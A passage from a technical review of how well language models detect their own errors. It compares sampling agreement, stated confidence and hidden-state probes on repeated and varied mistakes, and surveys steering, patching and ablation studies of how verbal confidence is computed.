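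One could instead require that the information be particular to the model giving the answer. With their disagreement test, Ashuach and colleagues found a modest amount of such information for facts and none for maths. Alternatively, one could require that the model's own weights extract the information, with no outside training. The 0.6B model meets that condition, since its margin ranked conclusions at 0.887 before anything was fitted, and it is fair to say that it had mostly computed the answer but not output it. Raising the score from 0.887 to 0.964 took a classifier trained on graded examples, and nothing in these experiments indicates that the model uses the additional information the classifier found.

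## Tests on errors a model repeats and errors it varies

A single AUROC for all of a model's mistakes combines different kinds of error. Orgad and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer each trivia question 30 times. When they asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. When they asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave 22 different names. The most common, Barry Lancet, came up four times, and the right one, Frederick Forsyth, came up once. Caerleon and Lancet are both wrong, but a test of agreement among samples would flag only Lancet as doubtful.

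Several studies therefore sort errors by whether the model repeats them when it answers again, then test each signal on each group. A probe adds little to sampling unless it also detects the repeated errors, which sampling can't detect.

### Sorting errors by resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define self-consistent errors strictly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then sample 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong first answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They compare meanings in the same way as for semantic entropy. Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers, and a manual check of 300 found one disagreement.

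Under this rule, the varied group includes many errors that majority voting would still return. A wrong answer with a probability of 90% appears in all 15 samples only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Temperature also affects the grouping, because lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between two tokens. If the choice between Caerleon and Blaenavon came down to one token, odds of 29 to 1 would become 841 to 1, and the chance of 15 identical samples would rise from 60% to 98%.

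Orgad and colleagues drew their 30 samples at a temperature of 1 and used looser groups:

- consistently correct: at least half the samples are right;
- consistently incorrect: at least half give the same wrong answer;
- two competing answers: a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, and their counts differ by five or less;
- many answers: there are more than ten different ones;
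- refusals: at least half the samples decline to answer.

The groups can overlap, and together they cover 96% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors on TriviaQA.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts errors by whether any rewording of the question gets a right answer. It warns that trying more rewordings can move an error from one group to another, so the labels describe the outcome of a particular test rather than a fixed property of the model. The same applies to labels from resampling.

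### Detectors on each group

Tan and colleagues tested four models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model and dataset, they built one set of repeated errors and one of varied errors, equal in size, and added the same number of correct answers to each. Their probe was a small neural network applied to the last token's hidden state, taken from the layer that did best on validation data. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

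| Detector | SciQ, varied | SciQ, repeated | TriviaQA, varied | TriviaQA, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.819 | 0.633 | 0.846 | 0.624 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.802 | 0.684 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.908 | 0.729 | 0.899 | 0.740 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.927 | 0.792 |

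Semantic entropy has the largest drop in AUROC on repeated errors, but the sorting makes that almost inevitable. These errors have an entropy of 0, which a correct answer can at best tie, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. (The TriviaQA value is slightly higher, probably because the entropy came from a separate draw of ten samples.) The sorting also raises its AUROC on varied errors, since each of them has at least one sample that disagrees.

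The probe's drop is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition. Correct answers are usually consistent, so when errors vary, a probe can do well by detecting signs of inconsistency. Repeated errors lack those signs, and the probe's AUROC falls from 0.925 to 0.792 on SciQ. Across all four models and both datasets, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors. Even these scores may be optimistic, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each group of errors, while a probe in ordinary use would have to learn both at once.

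Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, got similar results by selecting errors for confidence. They took wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Instruction-tuned models repeated 68.4% of these identically in ten samples. On 500 such errors and 500 equally confident right answers, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. Linear probes on versions of Mistral-7B scored 0.73 to 0.82 on a larger set of confident answers, depending on the layer. It isn't clear that each probe was scoring its own model's mistakes, since the base version made only 97 such errors in the main experiment and the probe set had 2,000.

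Repeated errors are also common in systems that look up documents before answering. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), all five sampled answers agreed on most errors from one standard retrieval method, so any score based on disagreement could flag at most 41% of them. Even with 20 samples, 68% of that method's errors on one set of multi-step questions still showed no disagreement.

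Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varied errors became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about level or increased slightly. Overall AUROC is an average over errors, so it depends on how many of them are repeated. With the SciQ scores above, semantic entropy would have an overall AUROC of 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were repeated and 0.67 if half were. The probe's AUROC would fall only from 0.90 to 0.86 with the same change. Agreement can therefore become a worse error detector as models improve. Reasoning may add to the problem by concentrating errors on the same wrong answers, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues.

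Repeated errors seem to be hardest to recognise in factual recall. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise each of their groups from the hidden states of a single answer. On trivia, AUROCs for four models were 0.84 to 0.90 for "many answers" but only 0.59 to 0.67 for "consistently incorrect". On maths, AUROCs for "consistently incorrect" were higher, at 0.69 to 0.91. Part of this difference may come from the make-up of the groups, because a maths set with few scattered answers gives the probe an easier task, closer to telling right from wrong.

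### Hidden states from a second model

If a model's own hidden states don't reveal a repeated error, another model's might. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one on only 9.6% of the questions. Tan and colleagues used this to build a cross-model probe. They run the question and the first model's answer through a second model, called the verifier, and train another probe on the verifier's hidden state. The final error score is a weighted average:

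score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × verifier probe

They chose λ, between 0 and 1, using validation data. With Qwen2.5-14B as verifier, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors on SciQ rose from 0.792 to 0.866. The gain averaged 0.057 on repeated errors and 0.028 on varied ones across the four models and two datasets.

A test of different verifiers suggests that the gain comes both from combining two models and from using a better-informed verifier. For repeated SciQ errors by Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Probes on two verifiers with 3 billion parameters did slightly worse alone, at 0.813, but raised the combined score to 0.836 and 0.845, so even a small second model contributes something new. With Llama-3.1-70B as the verifier, its probe scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, which ignores the first model's hidden states. The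 method then amounts to checking the answer with a better-informed model, and its score reveals little about what the first model encodes. The 9.6% overlap is ambiguous in the same way, since a 70-billion-parameter model would get many of those questions right anyway.

### Right answers that a model seldom gives

Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. They picked the answer with the highest probe score and compared its accuracy with three other ways of choosing. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA:

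| Questions | Most probable tokens | Random sample | Majority voting | Highest probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mostly right | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Mostly wrong, same error | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Two competing answers | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Many answers, one of them right | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The Caerleon question is in the third row, and the probe picked Blaenavon. Majority voting scores zero in that row by definition, because one wrong answer makes up at least half the samples. A random sample, at 0.15, is a better baseline, although it may be too low. If the probe gives nearly the same score to every copy of an answer, choosing between Caerleon and Blaenavon is closer to picking at random from two answers than from 30 samples. But if scores vary from copy to copy, the wrong answer has 29 chances to get the highest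 score. The paper doesn't report a baseline that picks at random among the distinct answers, which would help settle whether 0.15 is too low.

Over all questions, the probe beats majority voting by only 0.04, but on maths it does so by 0.13 for the same model. For the version of Mistral without instruction tuning, the probe scores lower than voting on trivia (0.62 compared with 0.65). When all 30 samples are wrong, no way of choosing among them can help, so the experiment doesn't offer a remedy for errors as rigid as those Tan and colleagues studied.

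Orgad and colleagues take the result to mean that a model can encode the right answer and still usually produce a wrong one. Later work gives this some support. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues that found cases where a model ranked a correct answer first but didn't generate it even after extensive sampling. It also describes a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues that found frontier models were limited more by recall than by what they encode. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the amount of hidden knowledge seems to depend on how well known the fact is. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 in the model's vocabulary on TriviaQA, but 42 on PopQA, which has more obscure facts.

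In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago can use that link to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but the same link can lead it to say wrongly that he was born there.

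To test this, they blocked attention from the tokens that name the subject and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated error otherwise. For LLaMA-3-8B, a probe at the last token had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. On associated errors, token probability did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 for LLaMA and 0.46 for Mistral.

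The sorting involves no resampling, so these groups aren't the same as repeated and varied errors. But associated errors tend to have concentrated output probabilities, so many of them would probably repeat. Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, which people are most likely to ask about.

The sorting accounts for some of the overlap between associated errors and correct answers, since it selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. The probe also used the last layer, which is seldom the best. Its scores on associated errors are still above chance, so hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond whether recall took place. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Cheang and colleagues compared answers about different subjects,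 while Orgad and colleagues compared different answers to one question, which all share a subject.

### Where agreement does better than a probe

In the table of answer choices, majority voting is clearly more accurate than the probe on questions Mistral mostly answers correctly, at 0.99 compared with 0.89. The probe replaces some correct majority answers with rare wrong ones. Sorting questions by how often Mistral is right favours voting in this group, just as it penalises voting on mostly wrong questions. But the probe still makes these mistakes, and a user doesn't know in advance which group a question belongs to.

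Agreement among sampled answers can also predict errors better than a probe when the probe is tested on a subject it wasn't trained on. On varied TriviaQA errors, semantic entropy beat a probe trained on science questions for three of the four models Tan and colleagues tested. The gap was widest for Mistral-12B, with AUROCs of 0.909 for semantic entropy and 0.858 for the probe. Agreement needs no training, so a mismatch between training and test subjects can't weaken it. But a probe trained on trivia beat semantic entropy on varied science errors for all four models. On repeated errors, the transferred probe always did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79.

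Suppose the model answers "Caerleon" and "Barry Lancet" to the two trivia questions from the start of this section, and someone wants to flag both answers. The semantic entropy of the samples is 0.15 for the first question and about 3.0 for the second, compared with 0 for a question the model always gets right. Any sensible cut-off would flag "Barry Lancet" and miss "Caerleon".

Orgad and colleagues didn't record stated confidence for these answers. If the model stated 90% or more for both, as small models usually do, an 80% cut-off would flag neither. The probe scored Blaenavon above Caerleon, but the available evidence doesn't show whether Caerleon's score was low enough to flag. The AUROCs for Mistral-12B on TriviaQA give a rough idea of how likely that is.

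| Signal | Caerleon, a repeated misconception | Barry Lancet, a scattered guess | AUROC, repeated | AUROC, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency | Missed: 29 of 30 samples agree | Caught: 4 of 30 agree | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Stated confidence | Missed if the model reports 90% for nearly everything | Missed for the same reason | 0.75 for P(True) | 0.85 for P(True) |
| Probe trained on trivia | Often caught | Usually caught | 0.82 | 0.91 |
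| Probe trained on science | Caught less often | Usually caught | 0.69 | 0.86 |

(The AUROCs for sampling consistency are those of semantic entropy.)

Tan and colleagues didn't test stated confidence, only P(True), which is a stand-in for it. Larger models may do better. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek made four errors that it repeated in every sample. Its stated confidence must have had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on those errors, even if they account for the entire gap between its overall AUROC and 1. Four errors are very few, but the result suggests that a model's stated confidence can sometimes reveal an error that sampling misses.

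No signal from the model is likely to catch every repeated misconception. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that persist across prompts from those that change with the prompt's wording, and argues that measuring uncertainty can't deal with the persistent kind. If a model learned a falsehood from its training data, finding the error may require checking an outside source.

### Detecting a bad step without predicting failure

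A probe can also detect that something is wrong without helping to predict the final answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number that was off by one or ten times too large. It tested four models, one of them in two modes, and trained linear probes to tell the corrupted problems from clean copies.

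The best layer had an AUROC above 0.98 in all five cases. The AUROC was still above 0.91 when the researchers trained the probe on four kinds of mistake and tested it on the fifth, so the probe wasn't just recognising particular kinds. The researchers then looked only at corrupted problems and tested whether the probe's score was higher when the corruption made the model fail a problem that it solved in the clean version. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53.

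Hidden states may still contain information about the coming failure. The researchers trained the probe to detect corruption, and every problem in the second test was corrupted, so there was little reason for its score to separate them further. A probe trained on failures might have done better. The test is also small. The study describes 258 traces per model over three conditions, which suggests about 86 problems in each, and the models solved at most 31% of the clean ones, so no more than about 27 problems per model could count as failures. With 15 failures among 86 problems, for example, the AUROC of a score unrelated to failure would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the test could easily miss a weak relationship in any single model.

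Stated confidence was no better. When the researchers asked for it in a fixed format, the models almost always gave extreme values, and answers given with very high confidence were wrong about as often as those given with very low confidence.

The researchers also had the model redo the previous step whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. The probe then raised a warning on 32% to 39% of the corrupted problems, down from 96% to 100%, but final answers didn't become more accurate. For Qwen2.5-3B, redoing the step corrected seven answers and made one wrong when the planted mistake was a wrong unit, but corrected two and made four wrong when it was a wrong percentage. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one the probe rated least corrupted corrected four of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and made none wrong. The counts are too small to show which policy is better, but the drop in warnings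 without a gain in accuracy suggests that the pattern the probe detects isn't the main cause of the wrong answers.

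## Experiments inside the model on how stated confidence is produced

A model computes its stated confidence from its own hidden states, yet Xi and colleagues' probe ranked Qwen3-14B's trivia answers much better than the model's stated confidence did. Information is lost or replaced somewhere between the answer and the confidence label. To find out where, researchers change hidden states while the model runs and check whether its stated confidence changes too.

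### Steering, patching and blocking

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers usually compute v by subtracting the average hidden state for low-confidence reports from the average for high-confidence reports. α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers toward lower confidence. If steering at one token changes the report but steering at the next token doesn't, the report depends on the first token in a way it doesn't on the second.

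Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In a common version, researchers damage the answer in the prompt so that the model can't assess it, then restore one hidden state from the undamaged run. If the stated confidence recovers, that hidden state carried enough information to produce the confidence. Ablation tests whether the model needs a hidden state by replacing it with its average over many questions.

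Researchers can trace the route information takes between tokens with attention blocking, the knockout technique Luo and colleagues used on their probes.

### From the answer to the confidence label

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues used all of these methods, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from Google. Their prompt showed a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a newline. It then asked for one of ten confidence labels and ended with "Confidence:". The two tokens that mattered most were the newline right after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces the label.

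Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the newline and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. It had no effect at the token after the newline. In the patching experiments, the newline also had its effect in earlier layers than the colon. Damaging the answer lowered confidence to the bottom label. Restoring the newline's hidden state recovered part of the lost confidence, most strongly at layer 25. Restoring the colon's hidden state recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30.

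To test whether the newline's hidden state carries only the content of the answer, the researchers moved it from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such effect.

The attention-blocking experiment used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, mostly at layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the colon to the newline changed about 21%, at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the colon directly to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control did. Confidence information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

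The information probably takes other routes as well, since each block left about four-fifths of the ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, cutting the link from newline to colon had no more effect than the control, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call the newline route dominant, which slightly overstates these results.

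They also conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically, because the request for a confidence label comes after the newline and so can't affect the newline's hidden state. But the prompt opens with a statement that the model will see an answer it gave before, and that may be enough to trigger the evaluation. A test on newlines from ordinary conversations would be more convincing.

The newline's hidden state also contains information beyond token log-probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the newline's hidden state explained another 38%. Interventions at the last token before the answer, which sets the probabilities of the answer's first token, didn't affect stated confidence. So stated confidence reflects more than how readily the model produced the answer. Even with this extra information,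 it predicted errors less well than average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

The newline also mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, although ablating it in Magistral had little visible effect. The researchers attribute the weak effect to copies of the same information in the reasoning trace.

Linear probes could recover both correctness and stated confidence even from tokens where steering and patching had no effect, including the one after the newline. The model doesn't seem to use the information at these positions when it states its confidence.

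### Which errors the model notices

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the newline also helps Gemma detect its own mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second attempt.

Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and 15 of the 755 right ones. A rejection is therefore strong evidence of an error, since about 84% of the rejected answers are wrong. A confirmation is much less informative, because about 18% of the confirmed answers are still wrong.

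A probe on the newline's hidden state predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of other signals, which included stated confidence and token log-probability. Among wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 and the combination 0.715. The newline comes before the request to check the answer, so much of what determines which errors Gemma will detect is already present by then. The researchers describe stated confidence as a "partial, lossy readout" of this internal signal.

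However, the probe predicted the model's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 68% of its errors, so a probe that predicted every verdict would miss the same errors. The study's test of successful corrections is closer to a test of hidden knowledge. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the newline probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the other signals did no better than chance (0.475). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.774 for the probe and 0.568 for the other signals. The hidden states therefore contain some useful information missing from the models' reports, although Gemma's contain only a little.

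When the answer was damaged, restoring the newline recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but ablating the newline alone had no effect at any layer. Ablating the answer's last token greatly reduced this ability, and ablating both tokens reduced it further at some layers. The two tokens seem to hold overlapping information, so the newline can support error detection without being necessary for it.

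### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models represent their accuracy separately from the confidence they state, and that their stated confidence draws on the second representation instead of the first. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One linear probe predicted how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state if asked to rate itself without answering. Both probes used the last token of the prompt, so the first predicts accuracy on a question rather than whether a particular answer is correct.

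For Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on test questions. The weight vectors of the accuracy and confidence probes were almost at right angles at every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means at right angles and 1 means pointing the same way).

It's tempting to conclude that the two scores have nothing to do with each other, but that doesn't follow. If the probes have weights w₁ and w₂, the correlation between their scores is

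ρ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their numbers vary together. The cosine leaves Σ out. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If one probe uses only the first number and the other only the second, their weights have a cosine of 0 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Small cosines are also common in large spaces. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in either direction. Noise in the fitted weights will tend to push the cosine towards zero too.

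Miao and Ungar anticipate part of this objection by extracting ten directions for each quantity instead of one. They looked for the combinations of accuracy directions and confidence directions whose scores correlated most. The highest correlation was 0.40 at one layer, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed all ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. This is better evidence than the cosine, and it suggests that the two quantities are largely separate but modestly related.

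In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that one direction controls how uncertain a model's ordinary wording sounds, and that this direction correlates only moderately with the uncertainty in the meaning of the model's answers. Adjusting it cut confident false answers by about 30% on average.

Miao and Ungar also report that the model's accuracy and confidence directions align less when it solves a problem while rating its confidence. For this comparison, they computed each direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low values from the average for high values. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to do both tasks. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model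 treats signs of effort as signs of confidence.

The name doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the model had not yet written any reasoning that could contaminate the rating. The combined prompt asked for the rating first and the solution second, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt. The change must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem, or from preparation for solving it. The +0.26 is also a reason for caution about method, since fitted probe weights for much the same two quantities had a cosine close to zero.

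Separating answering from judging confidence could still be good advice. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had already proposed that doing a task interferes with judging one's chances of success. In its method, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer, without answering any.

### Moving the report

If a model's hidden states contain an estimate of its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, one remedy is to steer the stated confidence towards that estimate. To find a steering direction, Miao and Ungar asked for confidence ratings on the same question with up to 11 different notes attached, some of which told the model to be very cautious. They then compared the hidden states behind ratings above 75% with those behind ratings below 25%. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along this direction lowered its average stated confidence on trivia from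 48% to 18%, or raised it to 88%. Because the notes produced much of the contrast between the two groups, the direction may partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

Their full method has two stages. A probe first estimates the model's accuracy on a question, and the researchers rescale that estimate with labelled data. They then look up the steering strength that should make the model state that number, apply it while the model rates its confidence, and average 50 ratings. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so its answers don't change. These are the results on maths problems:

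| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper summarises the improvement as four to seven times, though its results cover a wider range. In every case the target comes from a probe trained on graded answers, so the usual objection about labels applies. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline. Reporting the probe's number directly would probably be at least as well calibrated, and it wouldn't take 50 extra ratings. The experiment shows that stated confidence is easy to control, but it's weak evidence that the model could have used the accuracy estimate unaided.

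*Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the parts of the model that raise stated confidence. The researchers took questions that small Qwen and Llama models had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one, and traced which components accounted for the change in confidence. They found a small set, mostly in the middle to late layers and largely the same across question sets. Cutting the connections in this circuit removed 74% to 79% of the models' internal preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

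The search covered only cases where the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one, so the components may partly raise confidence in the model's own answers rather than confidence in general. But intervening on them also improved calibration across the full question set. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, ablating the top ten components reduced ECE from 0.570 to 0.018.

Moderate steering left a higher ECE (0.063) than ablation but had a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161). The answers were the same in both cases, so ablation probably lost resolution. This is plausible because replacing a component's output with one average for every question removes whatever the component contributed to telling questions apart.

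### Confidence as willingness to commit

Stated confidence may also have a function other than estimating correctness. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. For all four, stated confidence from the first round helped predict which questions each model would abstain on in the second, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities of the answer options. However, stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at predicting correctness.

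They also steered Gemma 3 27B. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The researchers built the steering vector from the margin between the model's best answer and the abstain option, which makes the large effect on abstention less surprising. Their mediation analysis attributes 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but its measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining, which is close to the outcome it's meant to explain.

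In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answers a question and states its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later it sees its answer again and chooses whether to submit it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The study then compares two AUROCs for the confidence scores, one for predicting that choice and one for predicting correctness.

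Across eight models, including four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. Option probabilities showed no such gap. In Gemma 4 31B, one probe just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The cosine between the two probes' weights was −0.01, but the earlier caution applies here too.

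A gap like this can arise even if the model has no separate willingness to commit to an answer. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%, confidence will predict abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran tries to rule this out by subtracting the part of stated confidence that option probabilities can predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither.

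That argument holds only if the noise doesn't also affect the decision. Suppose the model forms one estimate of correctness, which is often mistaken, and uses it both to state its confidence and to decide whether to submit the answer. Subtracting the good evidence would then leave mostly the mistakes, which would predict the decision but not correctness. The study found this pattern, so its result is equally consistent with a willingness to commit and with a bad estimate that the model acts on.

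### Lost information, training or another function

The lossy-readout explanation requires the hidden states to hold information about correctness that stated confidence leaves out, and the amount seems to depend on the questions. In Gemma 4, the correctness probe scored 0.66, about the same as stated confidence and option probabilities combined. In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, a probe just before the answer scored only 0.59, slightly below option probabilities at 0.62. Both experiments used multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA, and Xi and colleagues' probe also did much worse on SimpleQA than on trivia. The explanation is more plausible for TriviaQA, where Xi and colleagues' probe did much better than stated confidence.

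Some information is also lost at the last step, when the model turns its internal state into a particular kind of report. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number. The gap between the last two rates suggests either that numbers and abstentions don't come from a single willingness to commit, or that the model converts that willingness into a number very badly.

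Training pressure towards certainty could explain why the conversion goes wrong, so it doesn't have to compete with the other two explanations. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen stated about 88% confidence on average without steering, well above their untuned versions, while Mistral's hardly differed. Steering directions from the untuned models still worked on the tuned ones, so tuning hadn't erased them. But none of these experiments varied the training itself, and Kumaran offers training only as a possibility. (Fine-tuning can also be a remedy, by teaching a model to state what its hidden states encode.)

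The way models treat their own answers gives the commitment account some support. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answer when it appeared in the model's message and in the user's. As the title indicates, models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own. If stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, it shouldn't depend on who gave the answer, unless the model has reason to trust itself more than the user.

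A cleaner test of whether stated confidence reflects willingness to commit or an estimate of correctness would vary the penalty for a mistake while keeping the evidence fixed. As the penalty rises, willingness to commit should fall, while an estimate of correctness should not change. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty and found that stated confidence didn't respond. But the models also almost never abstained, even when penalties were so extreme that frequent abstention was the best strategy. Because their behaviour changed so little, the stable confidence is consistent with both accounts.

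Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a given threshold, and it abstained more often as they raised the threshold. They had collected its stated confidence beforehand, without a threshold in the prompt. Asking for its confidence again at each threshold would show whether stated confidence changes with the decision to abstain or still depends on the evidence for the answer.

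## Comparisons across model size, post-training and reasoning mode

If training pushes models towards certainty, stated confidence should change when the training does. Researchers can test this by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat model its developer made from it by further training, known as post-training. The two share their size and original data, whereas GPT-4.1 and a small Llama model differ in size, data and training method all at once, so comparing them can't test this. A base model and its chat model still have different weights. Qwen3 models allow a stricter test because they have a setting that turns the written chain of thought on or off while the weights stay the same.

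### Eighty models on one exam

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro and compared three signals from each response: stated confidence, token log-probability and the rated confidence of the wording. The wording ratings did best on average, by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. The researchers left out probes, which need hidden states that commercial models don't expose, and used repeated sampling only in a supplementary test on Qwen3.

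They also checked whether the models with the best ECE had the best AUROC, using Kendall's rank correlation (1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated). The correlation was generally low, and almost zero for wording. For example, Phi-4-reasoning and Grok-3 beta had similar ECEs for stated confidence (0.075 and 0.081) but very different AUROCs (0.578 and 0.790). Phi-4-reasoning got 91.5% of its scored answers right, so it could have a low ECE just by reporting high confidence nearly every time.

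On average, the researchers dropped 17% of responses because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence score. For the smallest Qwen3 model, they dropped up to 5,000 out of 12,032. The scores for small models are therefore based mostly on questions where the models followed the required format.

### Larger models in one family

The Qwen3 results are more useful for studying size because these models had similar training. The table shows the post-trained versions. Agreement is the share of ten extra samples that match the original answer.

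| Parameters | Accuracy | Stated ECE | Stated AUROC | Wording AUROC | Agreement ECE | Agreement AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.334 | 0.628 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.299 | 0.698 |
| 4 billion | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.258 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.226 | 0.734 |
| 14 billion | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.178 | 0.768 |
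| 32 billion | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.082 | 0.817 |

The ECE of stated confidence falls by about two-thirds as model size increases, but this seems to reflect higher accuracy rather than better self-knowledge. Average stated confidence, again estimated by adding accuracy and ECE, stays between 0.90 and 0.93 at every size.

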